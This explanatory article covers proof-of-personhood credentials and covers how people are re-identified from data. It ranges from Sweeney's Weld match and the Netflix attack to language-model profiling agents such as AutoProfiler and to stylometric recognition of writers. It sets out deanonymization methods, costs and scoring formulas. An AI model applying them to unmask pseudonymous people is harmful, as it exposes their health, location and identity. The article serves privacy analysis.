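# Proof of personhood and mass re-identification by AI agents

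## What proof of personhood is and how people are re-identified

Proof of personhood is any method by which someone can show an online service that an account belongs to a real, unique human being. "Real" rules out software posing as a person, and "unique" rules out one person posing as several. Neither requires revealing who the person is, and the people who design such systems usually promise that the service will not find out. Re-identification means working out a person's name from an account or a set of data that doesn't include it. Skilled investigators have long done this by hand, one target at a time. AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out long tasks on their own, now do it too. Whether proof of personhood would help them re-identify large numbers of people depends on what a system discloses and to whom.

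### Why services ask for it

Anyone who can easily open many accounts can distort whatever a service counts per account, such as votes, product ratings or free trials. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, bots sent in nearly 18 million comments. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of what happens when nothing limits how often one actor can speak. The paper was published in August 2024 and revised in January 2025, and has 32 authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, the University of Oxford and elsewhere.

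They find that most of the defences services already use are failing. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture puzzles that once stopped bots. Phone numbers and email addresses are not scarce enough, since one person can collect many of them. Tools that detect AI-made content miss networks of bot accounts that only repost what humans wrote. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than the service needs to know, and AI can fake the picture. Limiting each person to one account would avoid these problems and make bans more effective, because a banned user could not come back under a new address.

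Employers have a narrower worry, that the people on a video call may be fake. World, the iris-scanning project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, cites the case of Arup, an engineering company, when it pitches its product to financial firms. In 2024 an Arup employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reproduces the pitch.

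A proof given at sign-up shows that a person opened the account, but not that a person writes the posts. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and run a romance scam through it. They expect the proof to limit the scale of such scams, since the scammer would have one profile instead of hundreds.

### Holder, issuer and service

A personhood credential is the form of proof that Adler and colleagues propose. The *holder* is the person who has the credential. The *issuer*, which could be a government, a company or a charity, checks people and gives out credentials. The *service* is the website or app that asks for the proof. The issuer certifies only that it believes the holder is a real person who has not had a credential from it before.

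Enrolment comes first. The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a person, and the issuer checks that it has not enrolled this person already. In the construction that Adler and colleagues sketch, the new holder then adds one public key to the issuer's list of valid keys and keeps the matching private key secret. (The two keys are linked numbers, and nobody can feasibly work out the private one from the public one.)

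Whenever a service later asks for the credential, the holder's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that pairs with some public key on the issuer's list", so the service never learns which key. To limit accounts, a service also needs a nullifier, a value that the device computes from the credential and the service's identity. A second sign-up with the same credential produces the same nullifier, so the service can refuse it.

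Adler and colleagues set two requirements for any system that deserves the name.

Under the *credential limit*, an issuer aims to give each person at most one credential. The issuer has to check for duplicates at enrolment, and either set an expiry date or re-check holders periodically, because people lose, sell and lend credentials. The limit applies per issuer, so one person could have up to three accounts on a service that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single one whose terms everybody would have to accept.

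*Unlinkable pseudonymity* means that the holder of a credential uses a different pseudonym with each service. The issuer cannot trace where the holder uses the credential, and two services cannot work out that they share a user. Both must remain true even if the issuer and the services collude and pool their records, which makes the requirement hard to meet. An issuer that is able to trace holders but promises not to does not meet the requirement.

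A product on sale may meet both parts of this definition, one or neither. In a footnote, Adler and colleagues limit unlinkability to direct use of the credential and add that websites can still recognise people by other means, such as their browsers.

"Personhood Credentials", a 2024 paper, argues that such credentials can be trusted because AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or forge strong cryptography. An issuer can rely on the first limit without meeting the applicant by accepting a passport, since its holder had to go through an in-person process at some point to get it. The second limit depends on mathematical problems that nobody then knew how to solve efficiently. Even if the paper is right about both, these limits only make credentials hard to counterfeit. They don't stop someone from using an AI agent to find out who runs an account, because the agent can start from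 what the account has posted.

Every issuer also needs some fact about each person that the person cannot multiply at will, which engineers call the root of trust. Iris, face, palm and fingerprint scans reach the most people, since nearly everyone has at least one of these features, but they put sensitive data through hardware that the holder has to trust. Government documents spare the issuer from scanning people's bodies, and some passports and identity cards carry a signed chip that a phone can read, but around 850 million people have no official document. In social vouching, people the issuer already trusts vouch for newcomers. This is better at showing that someone exists than that they are unique, since a person with two separate circles of friends may collect two credentials.

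World uses iris scans for proof of personhood. According to the company's own description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, a device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code to check that the person has never enrolled before, and sends the encrypted images to the person's phone.

### How many people have one

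World has the best-documented deployment, but many more people have joined it than have been verified as unique. Eightco (2026), a company that took part in World's July funding round, reported that more than 39 million people had joined the network and that more than 18 million of them had passed the Orb's iris check for uniqueness. There was a similar gap in April 2025, when 26.1 million people had a World ID and an Orb had verified 12.35 million, according to World's own figures compiled in Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. News reports sometimes confuse the two counts. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that 17.9 million people had "signed up" as of April, which matches the Orb count, not the total. About 1.1 million of those people were in North America.

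Roughly one person in 450 worldwide holds an Orb-verified credential. The number of holders appears to be growing slowly, from 17.9 million in April 2026 to a little over 18 million in July. Use also seems light. World said in April that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, and Eightco put the total at more than 475 million in July. The difference suggests about 25 million proofs in a quarter, or between one and two per Orb-verified person, though this estimate is loose because both totals are rounded. All of these figures come from the company or its investors.

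World ID is gaining partners faster than holders. Tinder offers a verified-human badge in Japan, the United States and some other markets, and Docusign has signed up. World ID for Zoom became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers on October 18, 2026. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among its first partners, though World named no bank as a customer, according to Torpey. Some countries are largely closed to the project. Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, and regulators in Hong Kong and the Philippines ordered it to stop.

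The Zoom product also shows how far a system can depart from the definition, because it provides proof of identity. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes how it compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the video frame, then uses a badge to show colleagues that the caller is the person they expect. A bank may well want this, but the same company offers anonymous proof to other services, so anyone judging "World ID" must ask which of the two is being offered.

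### One person, three accounts

Suppose a woman called Ruth writes about her epilepsy on a health forum under an invented name, uses her real name on her employer's workplace site, and has a dating app profile with her first name and some photographs. All three services ask for proof of personhood. Whether those proofs can be used to link her accounts depends almost entirely on the value that each operator stores with her account.

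| What the operator stores | Forum, January | Forum, March | Workplace site | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global identifier | 7731 | 7731 | 7731 | 7731 |
| Service-specific pseudonym | F204 | F204 | W918 | D355 |
| Fresh value at every use | K62 | P09 | T47 | B81 |

If the forum and Ruth's employer use a global identifier, anyone who gets both sets of records can match them by number and see Ruth's name next to her posts about seizures. This takes no AI or guesswork, and it works for everyone who appears in both.

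A service-specific pseudonym removes the common number. The forum's operator still recognises Ruth when she comes back, and can ban her or refuse her a second account, but F204 and W918 have nothing in common. Within the forum, the pseudonym can still link her accounts. Suppose the rules allow two accounts, and Ruth uses one to write about her epilepsy and the other about her divorce. If both carry F204, the operator knows that the same woman wrote both, and so does anyone who steals the database. Adler and colleagues point out that a service could allow, say, three verified accounts per holder without being able to link them, though the system has to be designed to do this.

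If Ruth presents a fresh value at every use, even the forum cannot connect her use in January with her use in March. But fresh values alone don't let the operator count how many uses came from the same person, so they suit a service that only needs to know that a person is present at that moment.

The same distinction exists in ordinary web logins. OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one site with an account they hold elsewhere, has for years had "public" and "pairwise" identifiers, which correspond to the global identifier and the service-specific pseudonym. *OpenID Connect Ephemeral Subject Identifier 1.0* (Sakimura and Jay, 2026) adds a third type that prevents a site from connecting one visit with the next. Connect2id's *Pairwise subject identifiers*, a guide from a maker of login software, warns that pairwise identifiers fail if the sites also receive the user's email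 address. Ruth's F204 and W918 would not protect her if she had given both services the same address. The login standard is also weaker than a personhood credential should be. The login server issues both pseudonyms and so knows that they belong to the same user, which unlinkable pseudonymity does not allow.

### Finding the person behind an account

Even if the credential works perfectly and no two sites hold the same value for Ruth, her posts could still be used to identify her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes re-identification as two steps, profiling the anonymous writer and then matching the profile to a known person.

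Profiling relies on *attribute inference*, working out facts the writer never stated. If Ruth often posts at four in the morning and grumbles about the handover, a reader may guess that she is a nurse on night shifts. Matching is a form of *record linkage*, deciding that two records belong to the same person. Linkage can leave the person only partly identified. For example, connecting Ruth's forum account to her dating profile yields only a face and a first name. Re-identification is complete when these links lead to a record that identifies her, such as a hospital's staff page.

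The *anonymity set* is the group of people any one of whom could have produced a given post or proof. If a forum accepts Orb-verified World IDs and learns nothing else about a user, her anonymity set has about 18 million members. If the forum learns that she is in North America, the set shrinks to about 1.1 million. If it learns that she enrolled at an Orb in her own office, where sixty people did the same, the set shrinks to sixty, and a single remark about night shifts may be enough to identify her. None of this requires breaking any cryptography. The size of the set can also overstate how anonymous someone is, because its members are seldom equally likely to be the writer. A set of a thousand people in which one is the writer with 90% probability protects that person very little.

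*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a linker, whether a human investigator or an AI agent, matches accounts to people. Suppose a linker gets 1,000 pseudonymous forum accounts and a pool of staff pages, and can either name each account's owner or abstain. If 800 of the owners have a page in the pool, and the linker returns 500 names of which 450 are right, its precision is 90% (the share of its answers that are correct, 450/500) and its recall is 56% (the share of findable people it found, 450/800). Low recall leaves more account owners unidentified, and low precision means that more bystanders are named by mistake. A linker can raise its precision by answering only when it is surer, but this lowers its recall, so researchers fix the precision and compare recall, commonly as "recall at 90% precision".

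Lermen and colleagues note that re-identification gets harder, whatever the linker's skill, as the candidate pool grows and as the prior match rate falls. The prior match rate is the share of targets who are in the pool at all. Suppose a linker correctly names half of the targets who are in the pool and wrongly names someone for 5% of those who are not. If 800 of 1,000 targets are in the pool, it gets 400 right and 10 wrong. If only 100 are in the pool, it gets 50 right and 45 wrong, so just over half of the names it gives are correct. Lermen and colleagues run most of their experiments with every target in the pool, which they acknowledge is the best case for the attacker.

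### What "mass" and "enable" have to mean

Whether a credential enables mass re-identification is a question without an answer until both words have a meaning that someone could check.

Mass re-identification means identifying many people at a low cost per person. Police could already spend a month unmasking one dissident twenty years ago, which is serious but not mass re-identification. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mainly lower the cost of this work, since a good investigator would notice the same clues. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile to run, so 100,000 accounts would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000, which a government agency or a mid-sized company could afford.

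A credential "enables" re-identification only if the same attacker would succeed more often with it than without it. A fair test compares recall with and without the traces the credential leaves behind, keeping the accounts, agent, budget and precision the same. Suppose an agent can already name 40% of a forum's users from their posts. If it still names 40% after the forum introduces a credential, those users have a serious privacy problem, but the credential did not cause it. If the figure rises to 60%, the credential accounts for the additional 20 points.

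Adler and colleagues suggest that proof-of-personhood credentials might make tracking harder where sites now rely on reused email addresses and phone numbers. That holds only if the credential replaces them. A forum that asks for an email address, a phone number and a proof of personhood still collects the same identifiers that could be used to link its users to their accounts elsewhere.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Orb's Eye*, from the US National Defense University, warns that an authoritarian regime, or anyone else who controlled where Orbs go, would gain a worldwide means of tracking and profiling people. The credential itself would allow this only if something in the system, such as a shared identifier, a log or a record the issuer kept, linked one use to another or to an enrolment.

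## Past re-identifications and the data that gave people away

Most of the well-known re-identifications began with data that someone had published on purpose after taking out the names. What remained still pointed to individuals. Sometimes it was a few ordinary facts, such as a date of birth, and sometimes a long record of what a person had done. In other cases the publisher had kept an identifying number and disguised it badly. A proof-of-personhood system can go wrong in all of these ways. (Thefts of identity documents, and the leaks that followed South Korea's law requiring real names online, are a separate problem, because those records had names in them from the start.)

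### Date of birth, sex and postcode

In the 1990s the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees gave researchers hospital records without names or addresses, but with each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code (the US postcode). Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter roll, which listed the same three facts next to the names of 54,805 voters. She looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the roll had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. She used his birth date, sex and ZIP code to find what she took to be his hospital record, and sent it to his office.

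Facts that identify people only in combination are called quasi-identifiers. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex would together single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. For each age band in each ZIP code, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. People aged 19 to 24 have 4,380 possible combinations (365 days, six years and two sexes). If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique.

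This rule overcounts because people's birthdays aren't spread evenly over the calendar. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them have a combination to themselves. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) calculated how many people would have a unique combination by chance, and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap between 61% and 87%, but the counting rule accounts for at least part of it. Lermen and colleagues still repeat the 87% figure in the opening of their 2026 paper.

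The match with Weld was also less certain than the story suggests. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) pointed out that the voter roll covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so the record could have belonged to a man with the same birthday who wasn't on it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%, and a lower estimate of the number of men gives 66%. These figures are probably too low, since the roll had already ruled out the registered men. If about 35% were unregistered, as among adults in the city generally, the chance would be nearer 85%. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) used a statistical model of the population and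 put the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77%. News reports settled the matter. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis, which anyone could check against the record.

Later tests show that re-identification depends heavily on how detailed the published facts are. Sweeney's team tried the same three facts on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and medical histories. Schneier (2013) reported in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles gave all three facts, and that the team named 241 of those people. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84% to 97%.

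The result was very different under the US health privacy rules that took effect in 2003, which let publishers of medical data give only a patient's year of birth and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones describes a government test in 2011 in which a team of statisticians bought a commercial database and tried to name the patients in about 15,000 such records, and the hospitals confirmed two matches. This is consistent with Golle's finding that sex, ZIP code and year of birth alone single out 0.2% of Americans.

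Enough vague facts together can identify a person. Rocher and colleagues calculated that adding the fact that Weld had five children would have raised the chance of a correct match from 77% to 99.8%. With 15 demographic facts, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. The researchers were responding to statisticians who say that everyone in an incomplete data set can plausibly deny that a record is theirs.

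Anyone assessing a personhood system should therefore ask what it discloses besides personhood, and how many holders share the same disclosed details. A proof that the holder is over 18 reveals very little. If it also included the holder's date of birth, sex and postcode, it would give every service that checked it the three facts Sweeney used to re-identify people, certified by the issuer.

### Searches, films, phone calls and purchases

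In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users, replacing each username with a number. Reporters from the New York Times picked one number and read the searches listed under it. The user had looked for landscapers in a small town in Georgia and for several people with the same surname, and the reporters soon found her, a 62-year-old widow. They could identify her because the number linked three months of her searches, any one of which would have told them almost nothing.

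Netflix made a similar mistake two months later. It offered a million-dollar prize for a better way to recommend films, and published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to work with. Each rating had a date and a subscriber number. The company said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of it. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that the claim was wrong.

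Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, roughly when, and roughly how highly. The algorithm compares this knowledge with every subscriber's record and gives each record a score:

score = sum over the known films of w × (e^(−rating difference/1.5) + e^(−days apart/30))

Each of the two terms gets nearer to 1 as the ratings and dates get closer. The weight w is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film that 50 people rated counts about three times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. Less-rated films get more weight because knowing that someone has seen an obscure documentary narrows the search far more than knowing that they have seen a blockbuster.

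The highest score is not enough for a match, because some record always comes top, even when the target isn't in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore divided the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result was 1.5 or less, the algorithm returned no match. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 and the best record scores 3.0. A runner-up at 1.2 gives a result of 3.6 and a match, while a runner-up at 2.6 gives 0.8 and no match. When the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm usually returned no match.

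Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight singled out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular. Netflix's alterations to the data made little difference. The researchers obtained the real histories of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 rating out of 306 had been changed for one, and at most 5 out of 229 for the other.

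Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves and then degraded it, so these percentages give the chance of success for someone who already knows those things about a subscriber. They don't measure how often a stranger could find them out. To test the method with public information, the researchers searched the Netflix data for a few dozen people who had posted ratings on the Internet Movie Database, a public site. They found two apparent matches, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly everyone else the gap was 2 or less. They could not confirm the two matches, though gaps of that size are very unlikely to be luck. One of the two records let them guess the person's politics and religion from films he had never rated in public.

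Location is at least as revealing. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four of these points, chosen at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of people. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Four purchases, each with only the shop and the day, singled out 90% of them. Coarser data protected most people only when few of their purchases were known. When the researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, rounded dates to 15 days and gave only rough prices, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%.

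Both studies measured uniqueness and did not identify anyone. To use the result, an attacker must already know where a particular person was on four occasions, perhaps from posts with a location attached. Critics objected that a record unique among a million people may not be unique in a whole country. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a data set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, replied that his method gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique shares a record with exactly one other person. When they tried it on their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%. They extrapolated from one million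 people with their own model and estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million, though they could prove only that the share is at least 22%.

The original 95% does not hold everywhere either. In phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out only about 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. The share seems to depend partly on how often people use their phones. Even 75% is far too high to call such data anonymous.

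The privacy risk of a personhood system depends on whether anyone ends up with a list of times or places under a single identifier, and on how long that list can grow. If an issuer or app maker could log all of a holder's proofs, the log would resemble a phone record, and a few sign-ins at known times might be enough to identify the holder. Replacing the name with a random number would not help, as the AOL user found. Starting again with a new account would not undo the damage either. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone's film history is attached to their name, they can't discuss the same films under a new pseudonym without risking recognition.

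### Numbers that could be worked backwards

New York City's taxi regulator released records of more than 170 million trips in response to a request for public data. In 2014 a software developer, Vijay Pandurangan, found that he could recover the identifying number of every cab and driver. The city had tried to hide these numbers with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length string of apparently random characters. A good hash function can't be reversed, but anyone can run it on every possible input and see which one produces a given string. There were only about 20 million possible cab numbers, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

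*Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009), a study of a file-sharing network, had already warned that hashing internet addresses was not enough, because someone could hash all 4.3 billion of them and build a reverse dictionary. The researchers replaced the hashes with 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order of appearance. These numbers could not be reversed this way, but they still linked everything that one address did.

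*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how paparazzi photographs of celebrities getting into taxis often show the cab's number. Once the cab numbers were out, anyone with such a photograph could look up the trip and see where the passenger went. Using random numbers instead of hashes would have made this harder, but the time and place of the pick-up might still have singled out the trip.

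Economics Job Market Rumors is an anonymous forum that began as a place to share news about academic jobs. It is also notorious for abusive and misogynistic posts, as Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2025) note in *Anonymous Attention and Abuse*. The forum gave each poster a four-character username that changed from one topic to the next. Its software computed the username by hashing the topic's number together with the poster's internet address. In a 2024 study, the same researchers recovered the addresses behind about 66% of roughly seven million posts.

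A single username did not reveal much. Its four characters had 16 possible values each, which allowed 65,536 usernames, so about 65,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses fit any one of them. But someone who posted in a dozen topics from the same address left a dozen usernames. The true address fit all of them, while a wrong one had only a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting each. The researchers computed the username that every address would have produced in every topic and kept the addresses that matched far more often than chance would predict. People who posted only once or twice were much safer than frequent posters.

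An internet address may belong to a household, an office or a whole university, so tying it to one person usually takes the network operator's records. The researchers published totals for places and institutions instead of lists of posters. Even so, announcing the results changed what people wrote on the forum, according to their 2025 paper.

The forum had in effect built a service-specific pseudonym, with each topic as a separate service. It failed because outsiders could guess the only hidden input. An assessor of any personhood system therefore needs to know what its pseudonyms are calculated from, and whether an outsider could repeat that calculation for every possible input. At a billion attempts a second, trying every internet address takes about four seconds, while trying every value of a random 128-bit secret would take around 10^22 years. If a nullifier were computed from a passport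 number, the difficulty of guessing its input would be much closer to that of guessing an internet address.

### Why these attacks stayed rare

Even so, pseudonymous accounts on ordinary websites were mostly left alone. Lermen and colleagues explain that the known methods needed either structured data, meaning records with the same fields in the same form, or skilled investigators, whom nobody would pay to chase unimportant people. The cases above fit this explanation. Sweeney had two tables with three columns in common, and Narayanan and Shmatikov had two lists of films, ratings and dates. The AOL user's searches had no such structure, so reporters had to read them and then find her.

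Even with suitable data, re-identification could be expensive. Barth-Jones cites a 2010 study by Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin, who estimated that using voter rolls to name people in health records would cost from nothing to $17,000 per person, depending on the state. Anyone who found a match also had to check it. In the published studies, a hospital or the Personal Genome Project could confirm the names, but an outsider without that help would often have been unsure whether the match was right.

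"Rare" here means rarely reported. A company or police force that linked accounts for its own purposes would have no reason to publish what it found, as researchers and journalists do. Some reported cases were serious. According to Rocher and colleagues, journalists in 2016 identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of three million Germans and found details of their health and sexual preferences.

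Nearly all these methods would have failed on Ruth's posts on the epilepsy forum. The posts contain plenty of clues, but they are in prose, such as her grumbles about the handover, and her hospital's staff page has no matching field to compare them with. Unless her accounts shared an identifier, somebody had to read what she wrote and work out what it implied about her. Until language models could do that, a person had to spend hours on it.

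## What language models infer about the writer of a text

Language models can now infer a profile of the writer from a text. The profile usually fits many people, so it does not identify the writer.

### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

Most later work starts from an experiment by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labeled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and counted how often each model's first guess matched their labels. GPT-4 did best, at 85.5%, or 95.2% when any of its top three guesses counted. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and less accurate on age (78%, counting any guess within five years) and income (63%).

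In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The comment names no place, and the writer probably did not realise that it revealed their location.

GPT-4's 85.5% score covers only the attributes that the readers could settle with reasonable confidence, which were about two of the eight per user, or 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers. GPT-4 therefore recovered most of what a careful reader could work out, which is much less than everything about the person. The researchers did not ask the Reddit users whether the readers were right. But the readers, unlike GPT-4, could see which forum each comment came from and search the web.

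Two people spent 112 hours in total labeling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or four cents a profile. It never refused a request. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7%, and many of those refusals seem to have been reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence.

Much simpler software can detect some of the same signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained basic statistical classifiers on Reddit comments and found statistically significant traces of sensitive attributes, though the results varied a lot between communities. Even statistically significant traces may be too weak to support reliable guesses about an individual.

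### From 60 million people to about 330

Suppose Ruth lives in a country of 60 million people and has made four remarks on the epilepsy forum over the past year. The shares below are invented round numbers.

| Ruth's remark | What a model could infer | Share who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handover overran again" | She is a nurse | 1 in 150 people | 400,000 |
| "The tram was full of football fans" | She lives in the one city where the trams pass the stadium | 1 in 30 nurses | 13,333 |
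| "My year were the first to sit the new exams" | She was born within a particular two-year period | 1 in 20 of those | 667 |
| "My husband did the school run for once" | She is married with school-age children | 1 in 2 of those | 333 |

The calculation is 60,000,000 ÷ (150 × 30 × 20 × 2), or about 333. It assumes the facts are unrelated, which they seldom are in practice. If the city has a large teaching hospital, more than 1 in 30 of the country's nurses will live there, and the final group will be bigger.

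Four inferred attributes are not enough to identify Ruth. Someone who picked one of the 333 at random would almost certainly accuse the wrong person. The inferences may also be wrong. If each has an 85% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are right is 0.85⁴, or 52%, which leaves a 48% chance that Ruth isn't in the group at all.

The group is small enough to be worrying, though. Eight or nine more details that each halved it would leave one person. Ruth's epilepsy alone could narrow the 333 to about three, if one person in a hundred has the condition. But a hospital's staff page doesn't list illnesses, so this clue would help only someone who also has a record of them, such as an insurer or Ruth's own employer. A personhood credential that disclosed her country would have supplied the starting figure of 60 million.

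### AutoProfiler

People who post a lot disclose far more than four things. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system called AutoProfiler that collects a user's posts and writes the profile without human help. It divides the work between four agents, an arrangement the researchers modelled on the way police profile unknown offenders:

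- The *Strategist* decides what to do next.
- The *Retriever* fetches the user's posts, ten at a time.
- The *Extractor* lists the personal details it finds in them, each with the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
- The *Summarizer* merges these with the existing profile and sorts out duplicates and contradictions.

The cycle repeats until no posts are left. In the team's test on Twitter, now X, the process took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per user with GPT-4. A person would need about an hour.

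Du and colleagues first ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments in five months. It produced an average of 86 attributes per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed a direct identifier, such as a name or an email address, but disclosures of health problems, family troubles and past addictions were common. The researchers also noticed that users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to keep identifying details to themselves, so many people on pseudonymous sites are evidently already somewhat careful.

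Nobody knew the Reddit users' real attributes, so the team measured accuracy on Twitter posts from the 100 most-followed individual accounts, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students. They first masked names, places, organisations and numbers in the posts. Between 82% and 91% of the inferred attributes were correct, depending on the model and the group.

The paper's other accuracy range, 85% to 92%, measures how often GPT-4 named the right person when given finished profiles of the 100 most-followed accounts and told that each belonged to a well-known public figure. That range covers profiles written by five different models, and with profiles written by GPT-5 the figure was 95%. A reader could easily mistake these figures for a rate of unmasking, but the accounts belong to some of the most famous people in the world. GPT-4's training data included a great deal about them, while little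 has been written about Ruth.

In a much smaller test on ordinary people, researchers took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifying and searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched. Between one and five LinkedIn members fitted each user, and in one case location, occupation, education and sex left a single person. When the researchers searched with less detailed attributes from a commercial tool that detects personal data, between 340 and 620 members fitted each user. Fewer members also fitted users who posted more, with about 10 for those with more than 800 comments and 88 for those with fewer than 300, though each group had only five users.

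The study did not show that AutoProfiler can name people. The researchers left out a component for doing this, partly on ethical grounds, and confirmed none of the LinkedIn matches. They call their estimate conservative because some Reddit users have no LinkedIn profile or an outdated one. But when a user has no profile, the only match can be someone else. Lermen and colleagues have since tested agents that also do the matching.

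### Photographs

Phones often store coordinates in a photograph's file, and careful users remove them before posting, but the picture itself can still reveal where it was taken. *GeoCloak*, a November 2026 paper on defending against this, shows a model locating a street photograph in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, with an error of 0 km. *GeoCloak* then makes a small edit to one of the visual cues. The picture still looks natural, but the same model now places it in Bucharest, 5,243 km away. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often either the attack or the defence works.

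*Not Where You Think* (2026) points out that the established methods for protecting location data cover coordinates and travel records but not what a picture shows. The attacks it studies use general-purpose models that are available to anyone. However, photo-location tests may overstate how well some systems can locate a photograph. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that "photographer leakage" changes which systems rank best, which suggests that some do well partly by recognising whose photographs they are looking at. A photograph can help a model profile someone in the same way as Ruth's remark about the tram. If a model recognises her street from the view out of her kitchen window, that narrows down who she might be much further than the name of a city would.

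### Recognising a writer from one text

Recognition by style identifies a writer by name without first building a profile. Older methods needed a list of candidate authors. The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) still needs one, because it compares a text's vocabulary, sentence structure and readability with those of each candidate. In 2026 it became clear that the newest models can often identify a writer without such a list.

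The early evidence was anecdotal. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished passage of 125 words about a Ukrainian television series, and it named her as the likeliest author. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that a friend got the same answer from Claude on his own computer, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that one of its writers, Tom Chivers, repeated the test successfully, though he used part of a book he published in 2019, which the model may have read in training. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names, but a writer did not have to be famous. Stevens, in *claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor of internet personalities, and Claude recognised him even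 from his private instructions to the chatbot, after he had removed his location and his most distinctive preferences.

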